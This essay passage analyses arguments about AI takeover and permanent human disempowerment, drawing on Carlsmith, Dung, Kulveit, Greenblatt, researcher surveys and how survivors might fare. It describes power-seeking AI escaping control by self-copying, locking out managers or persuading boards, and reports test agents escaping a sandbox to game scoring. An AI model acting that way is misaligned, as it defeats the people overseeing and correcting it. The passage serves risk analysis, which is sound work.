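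The fourth premise looks the weakest, because human rulers need other humans. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states have needed people in their security forces, who can refuse orders. States also depend on their populations for taxes, soldiers and officials. A typical worker may have no influence on the government and still be safer because the government needs workers. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less responsive to their citizens, which suggests that this dependence matters. It doesn't always protect people, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that human-run states have committed genocide. But if AI systems could do all the work, people would lose whatever protection the dependence gives them, and the income in the fifth premise would depend on their rulers' goodwill.

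The first premise is about individuals, so it leaves out what people can do together. If a hundred people are pushing a broken-down bus that sixty could move, the bus would still move without any one of them, but together they are moving it. Elections and strikes work in much the same way. Under the rulers in the opening case, people could not change what happens even if they all acted together.

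According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, humanity as a whole has no defined seat of authority, no explicit objectives and no deliberately designed way of pursuing them, and some writers argue that it never had control to lose. But the same paper cites the ozone layer as a success. People noticed that certain industrial chemicals were thinning it, agreed to ban them and carried out the ban, and the layer has been gradually recovering. Humanity therefore has some collective power, even if it often fails to use it.

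Institutions can also change. Someone living under a dictatorship may have no more influence today than a person under AI rule, but South Korea and Taiwan both went from autocracy to democracy. Kulveit and colleagues attribute this partly to their rulers' need for educated citizens, so the hope of such a change depends partly on rulers needing people. Still, Millidge's examples are mostly of people who are powerless now, and comparing their current influence with that of people under AI rule leaves out whether they could gain power later.

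The third premise assumes that people would keep control of their private lives, where they do have some power now. AI could erode that power too, even for people who have never influenced the economy. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in individual conversations with AI assistants, and gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might pressure them, without their noticing, into ranking economic needs above the environment or the other way round. The paper counts the loss of a skill as disempowerment in this sense only if it affects how accurately people see the world or how well they can act on their values.

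Millidge's argument is still a useful corrective to describing humanity as if it were one person in control. It suggests, plausibly, that many people would notice little change in their daily lives as long as AI systems treated them well. But it doesn't show that they would have lost nothing, because contented people can still lose the power to respond together if things go wrong.

### The aristocrats who stayed rich

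A commenter on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* compares humanity's position under gradual disempowerment with that of the European aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. The commenter argues that aristocrats lost power as a class, but many probably gained as individuals and some became industrialists. The commenter thinks that peacefully sharing the future with AI systems might be no worse, especially if those systems deserve moral consideration.

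The British case fits fairly well. According to a history textbook published by Macmillan, industrialisation did little material harm to landowning aristocrats. Around 1850, more than half of Britain's cultivated land still belonged to a few thousand families, and landowners dominated Parliament for most of the nineteenth century. But they declined as a class, because wealth from the cities became more important and they had to make way for businessmen.

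The post itself draws a less comfortable lesson from the same history, in which aristocrats began with most of the capital and control of the political system but lost their dominance within one or two hundred years. Much of the new wealth came from factories and railways and went largely to newcomers. Humans who owned everything at the start of an AI boom could similarly lose their position if the best investments were in things they didn't understand or couldn't buy.

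Britain is also a favorable example. Another commenter on the post mentions the French royals and the Qing dynasty, and remarks that people notice the royals who survived and overlook the rest. Conquest, revolution and land reform ended many noble fortunes, so nobles who lost power did not always grow richer.

Even the lucky aristocrats had advantages that humans might lack under AI rule. The people who displaced them were human, needed the same food and air, and lived under laws that protected everyone's property, including their own. AI systems might not share these reasons to keep the laws. *When AI comes for the elites* describes a much worse precedent. Workhorses were physically strong but had no social power, and their numbers fell from 21 million to 3 million after engines replaced them. Humans would start in a far better position than horses because they own property and write the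 laws, but that protects them only as long as AI systems respect property and law.

The aristocrats also suffered a milder kind of loss than the people in the opening case, who have no vote that counts. The aristocrats gave up their privileges to a wider public that still included them, and in a democracy their descendants can vote like anyone else.

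## Why arguments about power-seeking AI end in disempowerment rather than death

The usual argument about power-seeking AI supports the conclusion that humans would lose control much more directly than the conclusion that they would die. Because power helps with almost any goal, an AI system whose goals conflict with those of humans has a reason to escape their control. Once it escapes, it has what it needed, and whether it also kills people depends on other factors, such as whether they can still threaten it or are living on land it wants.

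Suppose an AI system runs a company's factories with the goal of making as many batteries as possible, and the managers plan to replace it with a system that will make fewer. The AI could stop them by copying itself to servers abroad, locking them out of their accounts or persuading the board to keep it. It could also kill them, but that would bring in the police and achieve little that locking them out wouldn't.

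Carlsmith explains harm to humans in the same way. Harming or destroying people might be useful to an AI system if they were actively threatening its goals or competing with it for resources, even if it didn't hate them or want the atoms in their bodies. A takeover could therefore still kill everyone, and how likely people are to survive one is a separate question.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, investigators found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked and outwit it. On this account, the attack is a small real example of AI causing harm as a means to a goal. The agents gained nothing like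 political power, though, so the episode illustrates only the first step of the argument.

The argument also gives a reason to expect the loss of control to last, which is that a power-seeking AI system would work against every attempt to correct it. Nuclear contamination, Carlsmith remarks, is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup. Even if humans reached a compromise that let such a system keep some of its power, it would probably have reasons to seek more if its goals were long-term.

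Extinction is one way of losing power for good, so it can't be more likely than permanent loss of power overall. If AI has a 20% chance of permanently taking power from humans, and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does, the chance of extinction by this route is 10%. Someone who argues only for the 20% chance of disempowerment doesn't have to defend the 50% estimate as well.

### Six premises and their probabilities

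Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power over people would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power today, such as science, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. The table gives his 2021 probability for each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, and the probability that that premise and all the earlier ones are true.

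| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
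| 5. This grows until nearly all humans are permanently powerless | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure is Carlsmith's forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers to substitute their own. The second leaves a 20% chance that such systems turn out not to be very useful, perhaps because collections of narrow tools do most jobs just as well.

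The third premise cuts the remaining probability by more than half. Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build a capable system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but developers only need one that won't seek power in the circumstances it actually meets. They can also limit its abilities, monitor it and train it against any power-seeking they observe. The premise also requires dangerous systems to look attractive enough to deploy. A system might hide its goals, or a developer might knowingly deploy a dangerous one for fear of falling behind.

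A trillion dollars of damage is about what six Hurricane Katrinas would cause. Carlsmith expects a good number of smaller failures before anything on that scale, which would give people a chance to react. He still gives the fourth premise a 65% probability, because he thinks less responsible developers would use the systems despite the risk and pressure others to follow.

The fifth premise gets a probability of only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage is far short of the end of human power. After a serious incident, people might recall products, pass laws or ban whole classes of system, and they have held back from technologies before, including human cloning. But a system with long-term goals might behave well for a long time after deployment, until openly seeking power was worth the risk.

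These figures are very uncertain. When Carlsmith used low and high estimates for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. He also warns that most of the people he discusses these questions with already worry about them.

Multiplying six probabilities may make the result too low, because people are reluctant to call anything nearly certain and every extra premise lowers the product. Carlsmith therefore tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is weak evidence, since he had tried to keep his numbers consistent across versions. When he later raised his overall estimate to above 10%, he gave no new figures for the separate premises.

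### Whether the loss of power would be a catastrophe

The sixth premise lowers the total by only about a quarter of a percentage point, and Carlsmith writes that he hasn't thought about it very much. A reader who accepted his other five figures but gave this premise 50% would get a total of 2.7%.

Carlsmith judges the loss by counting only the futures that civilisation could realistically reach. AI rulers could in principle choose to create a wonderful future, but he compares this to his own freedom to jump out of a window, an option he has but isn't going to take.

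Carlsmith concedes that disempowerment would be much less bad if the AI systems would create a good future on their own. One of the reasons he considers for expecting this is that all sufficiently intelligent minds might come to want the same things, because those things are right. He thinks this is a bad reason. If people build a chess program to lose, making it more intelligent won't make it try to win or reduce poverty, even after it learns what people mean by "good".

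Intelligent systems might also converge on cooperation because it benefits them. Carlsmith finds this harder to assess, but he thinks it would be unwise to rely on such cooperation when AI systems are much more powerful than humans. Strategic and intelligent humans have, after all, committed many atrocities. He also mentions that the AI systems might be conscious, enjoy their lives or share some human values, but he doesn't pursue these possibilities.

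The possibility of happy AI systems looks like the most serious threat to the premise, because it doesn't require AI systems to discover any moral truth. On the total view, a galaxy full of them could be worth a great deal. But the optimist has to be right about the particular systems that take over. By the time the sixth premise applies, those systems have done enormous damage in pursuit of power that nobody meant them to have. This doesn't show whether they are happy, but it is some evidence that they don't share human values closely enough to be reassuring.

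The premise covers only disempowerment that people didn't intend. Carlsmith thinks sharing power with AI systems, especially conscious and cooperative ones, may ultimately be the right path, and that some systems may have just claims to political rights. He wants humans to choose that path deliberately and with full understanding, and he doubts humanity is mature enough to choose yet.

This is a good reason to avoid losing control early, but it's less clearly a reason to call the result a catastrophe. If the AI systems happened to build exactly the future that wise humans would have chosen, humans would have lost nothing unless making the choice matters in itself. A more modest version of the argument is that a future nobody chose is unlikely to be a good one. That may well be true, but the premise then again depends on a prediction about what the AI systems would do.

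### An argument that stops at disempowerment

The philosopher Leonard Dung argues for a much stronger conclusion than Carlsmith's 5% or 10%, namely that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. The argument has four substantive premises:

1. By 2100, humanity will be able to build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering it.
2. If people can build such AI, they will, because the incentives are strong and coordinating to stop is hard.
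3. Some of this AI will be misaligned, because alignment looks like a hard technical problem and many groups may be building powerful systems.
4. Some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity, because doing so is useful for a wide range of goals.

The fifth step in Dung's formal version, from trying to succeeding, is true by definition, because an AI system counts as "capable" of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed if it tried. In the same sense, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is capable of beating Dung even if he chooses to lose. This definition makes the first premise very demanding, because all the ways humans might fight back, which Carlsmith considers under his fifth premise, become reasons to doubt that anyone can build a system this capable.

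Dung believes the first premise because AI has improved quickly as developers have made models larger, and because developers will be able to keep enlarging them for decades. A system also wouldn't need to be better than humans at everything. Being better at a few things, such as hacking, military strategy or persuasion, might be enough, particularly if it could run as a very large number of copies. Dung concedes that a nuclear war or some other huge disruption could halt progress, and tells readers to lower their confidence accordingly.

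Because the argument is logically valid, its conclusion must be at least as probable as all the premises being true together. Someone who thinks each premise is 80% likely if the earlier ones are true must therefore give permanent disempowerment a probability of at least 41%. Dung encourages this reading, which is more cautious than treating the argument as a flat prediction.

Dung uses "permanent disempowerment" to mean any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future. Extinction is one example. Another is a world in which human lives depend on what AI systems decide, as chimpanzees' lives now depend on what humans decide. Dung thinks extinction is the most likely form, but none of the argument's premises relies on this, so a reader who expects AI rulers to leave humans alive can still accept all four.

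### How people could lose power to AI that doesn't seek it

Dung's and Carlsmith's arguments both assume that AI systems try to take power. Kulveit and colleagues' argument for gradual disempowerment doesn't, because it starts from institutions that no longer depend on people. People might still vote and choose what to buy, but with much less influence.

People can often use one institution to correct another. If firms treat their workers badly, voters can demand new laws, and if a government ignores its voters, newspapers can embarrass it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would get harder as people lost influence in the economy, culture and the state at the same time. Economic power shapes politics and culture, and cultural changes affect how people vote and what they buy.

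Suppose AI systems do most of the work in a country, and a party proposes to tax the firms that own them and share the money out. The firms can spend far more on lobbying than the workers they have replaced, who can no longer go on strike as they could before AI. The firms also pay for the AI-written news that most voters read, which for years has carried predictions that such a tax would ruin the country. The government gets most of its revenue from these firms and doesn't want them to leave.

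Nobody in this example wants people to die, or even to be powerless, and extinction would need further steps. Carlsmith explicitly leaves out scenarios that don't centre on misaligned power-seeking, so any risk of this kind would add to his total.

The main criticism is that people would have AI to help them too. If AI systems are aligned with their users, anyone could ask an assistant whether they were losing influence and what to do about it. Assistants could go through draft laws, organise campaigns and bargain for millions of people at once. If they refused to help or gave misleading answers, the problem would be the familiar one of misaligned AI.

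Kulveit and colleagues don't think that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would be enough to prevent disempowerment, because the pressure to replace people comes from institutions and the competition between them. An AI system can faithfully serve a company by helping it replace its staff. An honest assistant might correctly tell the head of a firm that keeping human managers will bankrupt the firm unless its competitors keep theirs too.

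The criticism does seem strong against scenarios in which people don't notice what is happening until it's too late. It is weaker against scenarios in which they notice but can't act together. AI might help them coordinate too, by making it easier to draw up agreements and check that everyone keeps them. But an AI assistant can only help people use the bargaining power they have, so much depends on whether people act while firms and governments still need them.

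### One survey question for two outcomes

The best-known surveys of AI researchers don't distinguish between extinction and disempowerment. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, asks how likely it is that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, each respondent gets one of three versions of the question at random, one of which asks only about the next hundred years.

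In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered the general version. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

The latest edition came out in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general version. Across all three versions, the mean answer from 1,489 researchers was 18.2%. Of these researchers, 51% put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% at 25% or more.

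The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People often answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small change in opinion can move the median that far. In the 2023 results, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents had already given more than 10%, depending on the version of the question, according to the study quoted by IFLScience.

The latest survey also bears on Carlsmith's first premise. The researchers surveyed gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. That is a higher bar than Carlsmith's, and the date is well before 2070. But when the question was about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. According to Portfolio, the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large. If answers depend this much on wording, the exact risk figures shouldn't be given much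 weight either.

Only about 10% of the invited researchers replied. According to Portfolio, the sample probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences the survey samples from. It might also over-represent people who worry about AI. AI Impacts checked this in 2023 by looking only at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so the worried minority can't explain that result.

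Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the survey frames the question. AI Impacts replies to the related worry that talk of extinction discouraged some researchers from answering. In 2023, half of the respondents got a question about everyday risks such as misinformation before any mention of extinction, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end.

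The question combines two outcomes, a problem that better sampling wouldn't solve. An answer of 10% could mean a 9% chance of extinction and a 1% chance that humans survive without power, or the reverse. The word "similarly" makes this worse. Someone who thinks comfortable life under AI rule would be much less severe than extinction might leave it out, while someone who cares mainly about the long-term future might include it. The two could give different numbers even if they expected the same things to happen.

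Another question in the 2023 survey asked how good or bad advanced AI would be for humans. According to IFLScience, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example. That is somewhat lower than the share on the joint question, perhaps because some researchers think disempowerment is likely but not extremely bad. But the questions differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't measure how many people hold that view.

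Kauk put the joint question to 241 large language models and got a median of 10%, with much closer agreement than among the researchers. Kauk also asked them for the most likely cause from a list of four. Loss of control over AI, which includes power-seeking, made up 88% of the answers. Competitive pressure, which includes firms automating human labour until people depend on AI, made up 10%. These answers are weak evidence of which danger is greater because, as Kauk warns, they probably reflect what humans have written, including published surveys of experts.

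Public warnings often blur the same distinction. In September 2026 Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Chivers (2026) reported this under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, although Christiano doesn't mention extinction in the quoted words. Other estimates do cover extinction alone. SMARTmania reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. His figure isn't directly comparable to the survey's similar median, which also includes the chance that humans survive without power.

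## From neglect to confinement: the conditions in which humans might survive

Conditions for people who survived an AI takeover could vary widely. In his Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that humans could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". A contained population might run its own towns or live in cells. AI systems might also not bother to contain people.

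### How much people could still decide

In the mildest case, AI systems find most of what they want elsewhere and leave people plenty, perhaps the whole Earth and its sunlight. People would still decide nearly everything within their own territory, including their laws and how many children to have, although the AI systems would probably stop them from building a rival. An AI system might choose this if it gave a little weight to what existing people want, or if someone else wanted the Earth more. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, a misaligned Chinese system cares little about Earth and lets an American system do as it likes there while the two divide up space. People do well under this bargain, but only because a small group of humans controls the American system.

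AI systems could also leave people alone on an Earth that AI-run industry had ruined. This could happen without any motive concerning people, if the systems were reluctant to spend resources on cleaning up. People could still govern themselves, but they would have few good options. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, an AI called Consensus-1 spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, working around the people who live nearby. It then finds them too much of an obstacle and kills them with biological weapons. John Clark Levin, in his *Shortform*, doubts that people and such an AI could coexist for long, because people who expected the oceans to boil would fight desperately and either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them.

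Before the killing starts, the people in this ending live comfortably but depend on the AI. Most either go through the motions of a job or live on a luxurious basic income, and they can choose how to spend their money and time. Politicians still hold office but no longer decide much. Consensus-1 tolerates this to make sure it wins, because contented people don't resist while it gathers power. Such support lasts only as long as it is useful to the AI. An AI might instead support people because it cared about them, and writers disagree about whether people ruled for their own good would count as disempowered.

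In a reserve, people would have a bounded place to live, such as an island, a group of shelters or a habitat in space, and AI systems would use everything else. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI would destroy humanity, but in the comments he allows that humans might get a small future on an asteroid turned into a computer, in an alien zoo or even around a star. An AI might keep a reserve out of curiosity, slight concern for people or the hope of trading them to aliens. The residents could marry, run schools and perhaps elect a local council, but they couldn't leave the reserve or decide its size.

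Close confinement makes more sense for an AI that people could still harm, or one that wants their labour. Karnofsky argues that AI systems with only human-level skills could defeat humanity if there were enough of them, and estimates that whoever trained the first such system could run several hundred million copies. Systems like these would have more reason than a superintelligence to imprison the people they had defeated. Prisoners would decide very little, and some kinds of captivity could be worse than death.

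An AI could also keep people only as digital copies or records. After the killing in *AI 2027*, robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival". Storage takes few resources and lets the AI decide later what to do with the copies. A stored copy can't make decisions, but if an AI ran it in a large simulated world, the person might have more freedom than a prisoner in a real cell. The same ending also has bioengineered creatures, related to humans roughly as corgis are to wolves, that sit in office-like rooms and approve of everything they see. With no humans left, these creatures satisfy the AI's leftover desire for something like human approval.

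### When a digital copy counts as a survivor

Estimates of how many people would survive a takeover depend partly on how they count digital copies. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt counts it as a death if an AI uploads someone (digitises and runs their brain) without consent, unless the person would be fine with it on reflection. He also counts it as a death if an AI changes someone against their will into an extremely different person, for example by rewiring their brain to approve of the AI. People who choose to be uploaded count as survivors.

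A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that a copy nobody ever runs again is effectively dead, and Greenblatt agrees. The commenter expects most copies to stay paused, because an AI is very unlikely to meet aliens who care about humans. Greenblatt replies that running some copies would take so few resources that any motive to do so would probably be enough.

An AI that preserved people to trade them might prefer to keep them in storage. Another commenter points out that some buyers would rather have a pristine copy of humanity than a population that had changed over millions of years in poor conditions. Stored copies might appeal to more kinds of buyer, and the AI could rebuild the solar system later for a buyer who wanted living people. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted to do something to people that those people considered about as bad as death.

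Consent is harder to judge when an AI controls the alternatives. It might offer people a choice between death, a modest physical life and a far richer digital one, and most might choose to be uploaded. The same commenter thinks this would be ambiguous consent at best. Another suspects that many people, including religious people who hope that their souls live on, would rather die than become digital copies in an alien zoo.

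### What it would cost to keep people alive

Greenblatt expects that AI systems with effectively all power and no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. Their factories might boil the oceans, or the systems might dismantle the biosphere for energy and materials. Preventing the deaths would mainly slow the systems down, because they would have to build shelters and move people into them before the environment became lethal. Greenblatt guesses that this would delay expansion by less than a month, and thinks the delay would very probably be less than a year.

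An AI that wants distant galaxies would lose some of them by delaying, because they are receding out of reach. On Ord's estimate of how fast this happens, a year's delay would lose a fifth of a billionth of the reachable resources. Leaving the Earth habitable would delay the AI's expansion, since more of the early industry would have to be in space. In the comments on his post, Greenblatt puts this delay at under three years and probably under one. Three years would lose about 0.6 billionths, which fits his claim that preserving the Earth would probably use less than a billionth of all resources.

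Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources. Uploading could save much less than that figure suggests, because the AI would still have to round people up and scan them before they died. Greenblatt says in the comments that the delay from doing this seems comparable to the delay from moving people into shelters.

Once expansion was well under way, keeping humans comfortable would take almost no extra resources. Greenblatt estimates that giving humans an entire star after a few decades would take far less than one part in 10²⁰ of all galactic resources. Providing for humans would take a much larger share at the beginning, when the Earth and the Sun are most of what the AI has. An AI that got people through those years could therefore be very generous afterwards while giving up very little. Nesov uses similar reasoning in *Permanent Disempowerment is the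 Baseline*, where he expects disempowered humans to be fairly comfortable.

### Greenblatt's estimate

If misaligned AI takes over, Greenblatt expects about 50% of people to die and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. These figures exclude cases where the AI systems gain power through deals with humans and mostly keep those deals. By extinction he means that the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years. The table gives his figures for the three causes.

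| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die; 30% of people die on average |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 25% of people die on average |
| Active motives to kill | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |

The figures for industrial expansion start with an 85% chance that the AI systems have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough. It might not be enough if an impatient AI won't accept even a month's delay, or if several AI systems are in a race and any that slowed down would fall behind. An AI might also never get round to saving people, as human organisations rarely get round to their smallest priorities. Together, the figures give a 68% chance (85% × 80%) that the AI systems have such a motive and that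 it is enough.

Greenblatt raises the chance that AI expansion does not kill a large share of humanity to roughly 75%, because there is perhaps a 30% chance that the AI systems care much more about people, enough to spend over a thousandth of their resources on them, and because the systems might not want to expand quickly. That leaves a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including the 15% chance of extinction. The expected share of people who die is 30%, of which 15 percentage points come from extinction, about 7 from other cases of mass death, and about 7 from cases where a smaller share of people die.

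The takeover itself might kill most people or almost nobody. Greenblatt expects more deaths if the AI systems are weaker, because it would be harder for them to take or keep power without killing people. Failed attempts by other AI systems could also kill many people. In the comments, he compares takeovers to human coups, which are often surprisingly bloodless. Several commenters object that coup leaders need people to rule over and AI systems wouldn't. Greenblatt replies that rulers who live off mineral wealth also need few citizens, and that killing people can provoke resistance that a patient AI would rather avoid.

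Active motives to kill people contribute least to the risk of human deaths. An AI might develop strange preferences about people because they feature so heavily in its training, or somebody might pay it to threaten them. Greenblatt thinks both are unlikely.

The chance of extinction is therefore 15% from expansion, about 4% from the takeover (5% of the remaining 85%) and 4% from active motives. This comes to 23%, which Greenblatt rounds to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly 25 percentage points and brings the average share of people who die to about 50%.

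Greenblatt calls these "low-effort notes" on a very speculative subject. He became less optimistic during the discussion, raising his estimate of the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity from perhaps 25% to perhaps 35%. He doesn't think the exact figures should change what people do now, because survivors would still be disempowered and the future would probably be much worse.

Levin thinks a takeover would be unlikely to kill about half of humanity. He compares a takeover to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal accidents kill everyone on board, and only a few kill an intermediate share. Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone or keeps only a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%.

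He uses these figures to derive an average death toll of about 89% if there is a takeover. That average seems to exclude every future in which fewer than 1% of people die, so it would also exclude a bloodless takeover. It isn't directly comparable with Greenblatt's 50%. Levin's argument still suggests that the 50% is best read as an average of very different outcomes, and that a takeover in which about half of all people die may be one of the less likely ones.

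### Whether slight caring would be enough

For an AI that doesn't care about humans, even a tiny loss of resources is a reason not to spare them. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, imagines AI systems that surround the Sun with solar collectors. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so the systems would lose that share of their energy by leaving a gap for it. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and people can't expect Arnault to send them $77 just because he would hardly miss it.

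Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did care about humans, the size of the solar system would barely matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone, and the Earth alone receives far more sunlight than that. Soares similarly argues that rich supplies elsewhere wouldn't stop an indifferent AI from taking the energy stored in living things, because it can take the Sun's energy as well.

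Greenblatt and Paul Christiano agree that an AI with no motive to spare people would kill them. But Christiano replied to Soares that the important question is whether an AI would care about people even a tiny amount. He estimates that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more than that on many things, including honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano sees no plausible account of AI psychology that makes it nearly certain an AI wouldn't care at all.

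Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even slightly about humans, and to keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation of them. A commenter on Greenblatt's post makes a similar point, comparing the AI to someone who wants a pet and is satisfied with a plush toy.

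Even an AI that did care about actual humans might not devote any resources to them. One commenter imagines a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. Similarly, if an AI had to give up one galaxy out of a billion to spare the Earth, and it valued human survival as much as a thousandth of a galaxy, it would take the galaxy. The commenter thinks an AI that cared slightly about humans would give them a small share of its resources only if it had some special reason to divide those resources, such as a taste for variety.

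Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, in which an AI that cares slightly will give up a billionth of its resources for people, even after learning that a billionth is a whole galaxy. He points out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The commenter accepts that people often behave like this but thinks it is a poor model of systems trained by reinforcement learning. Another commenter adds that an AI might have a vast number of other small concerns, which together could outweigh its concern for humans.

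Greenblatt's definition largely resolves the objection about apples, but it also makes an AI less likely to qualify as caring slightly, because one that likes having humans around but wouldn't give up a galaxy for them doesn't count. The objection is therefore a reason to lower his 85% chance that the motive exists, and the estimate is very sensitive to that figure. One commenter on Redwood's site gives only a 10–15% chance that AI systems would care even a little, whether for people's own sake or for trade. With Greenblatt's other assumptions unchanged, 15% would mean that a slight motive saved people from industrial expansion only 12% of the time.

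Greenblatt guesses that about 60% of his case for the 85% figure rests on trade with other parties, who might compensate the AI for keeping humans alive, and 40% on the AI's own preferences. These parties could be aliens the AI meets, or distant civilisations it never contacts but whose choices it tries to predict. Trade of the second kind is called acausal trade. He later estimated a chance of about 35% that AI systems would themselves care enough to use more than a ten-billionth of their resources to keep people alive. Anyone who finds the trade arguments too speculative therefore has reason to be much more pessimistic than his headline figures suggest.

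### Threats, uses and rivals

Whether AI systems ignored or confined people would depend partly on whether people could still threaten them. In Soares's view, the threat is that humans who have built one superintelligence could build another, and killing them would be easier than monitoring them well enough to prevent it. Carl Shulman replies that a superintelligent society could assign several AI guards to every person, using an amount of energy that isn't large compared with what people need to live. If Shulman is right, a dominant AI could allow people a good deal of freedom inside a well-guarded reserve.

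A weaker AI might not be able to leave humans alive without putting itself at risk. Christiano thinks that weak AI systems could kill many people during a takeover, either to carry out threats or because they have no other way to make sure that humans aren't dangerous. People might therefore be in most danger from systems that are only just strong enough to win, in something like Bales's "Goldilocks zone".

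An AI that wanted human labour would have a reason to keep people alive, but it might also confine and supervise them so that they couldn't leave. Their labour would have to be worth more than the land, energy and sunlight they need. Yudkowsky argues that the economic case for trade doesn't guarantee this, just as it didn't guarantee that workhorses would get hay. Soares adds that a capable enough AI could turn the matter in human bodies into a better trading partner.

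An AI couldn't easily replace the original human population, so if it hoped to sell humans to curious aliens, it would have a reason to protect them and perhaps also to stop them from leaving or changing much. It might therefore keep them in a reserve or in storage. An AI that saw no value in people would have no reason to guard them unless they were dangerous.

Competition between AI systems could make even neglect deadly. Christiano considers such competition the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because AI systems as a whole would lose almost nothing from a short delay, but one that delayed alone could lose a great deal. Suppose two AI economies of equal size both double every month, and one stops growing for a month to build shelters for people. When it starts again, it is half the size of its rival, and its share of the total has fallen from a half to a third,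 a loss of far more than a billionth.

If both systems stopped for the same month, neither would lose any share, so AI systems that could make binding agreements might still spare people while giving up little. The rival systems in *AI 2027* do reach an agreement and design a joint successor to enforce it, but they agree to support each other's interests against humans. A commenter on Soares's post likewise suggests that several AI systems could divide up the universe and forget to include humanity in the negotiations.

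## Why permanence matters, and how long is long enough

A takeover that people later reverse usually doesn't count as an existential catastrophe. The argument for this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Most of the value at stake lies in the long future.
2. If humans lose power and later regain it, most of that future is still intact.
3. Therefore only a lasting loss of power can be about as bad as extinction.

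Fifty years of AI rule would take up one part in twenty million of a billion-year future, whereas extinction would destroy all of it. This argument is hard to reject for anyone who holds the total view and expects a very long future, but each step is open to objections.

How long AI rule must last to be almost as bad as extinction depends on how safe the future would otherwise have been. If humanity faced a 20% chance of extinction in every future century, it could expect to last only four or five more centuries. A thousand years of worthless AI rule would then eliminate nearly 90% of the future's expected value, even if any survivors regained power afterwards. People who accept that the risk is this high usually expect it to fall. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) mentions an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which the danger is greatest while a society can build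 doomsday technologies but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety.

A very long future may also be worth little more than a fairly long one. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and very happy people at a time. Hardly anyone would give this up for a gamble with a 99.9% risk of extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better. If value has an upper limit not far above that of this utopia, AI rule could take up most of a billion years with almost no loss of value, provided the remaining years were good. The paper argues against such a limit, partly because what we should do today would then depend on how well ancient and alien civilisations had fared.

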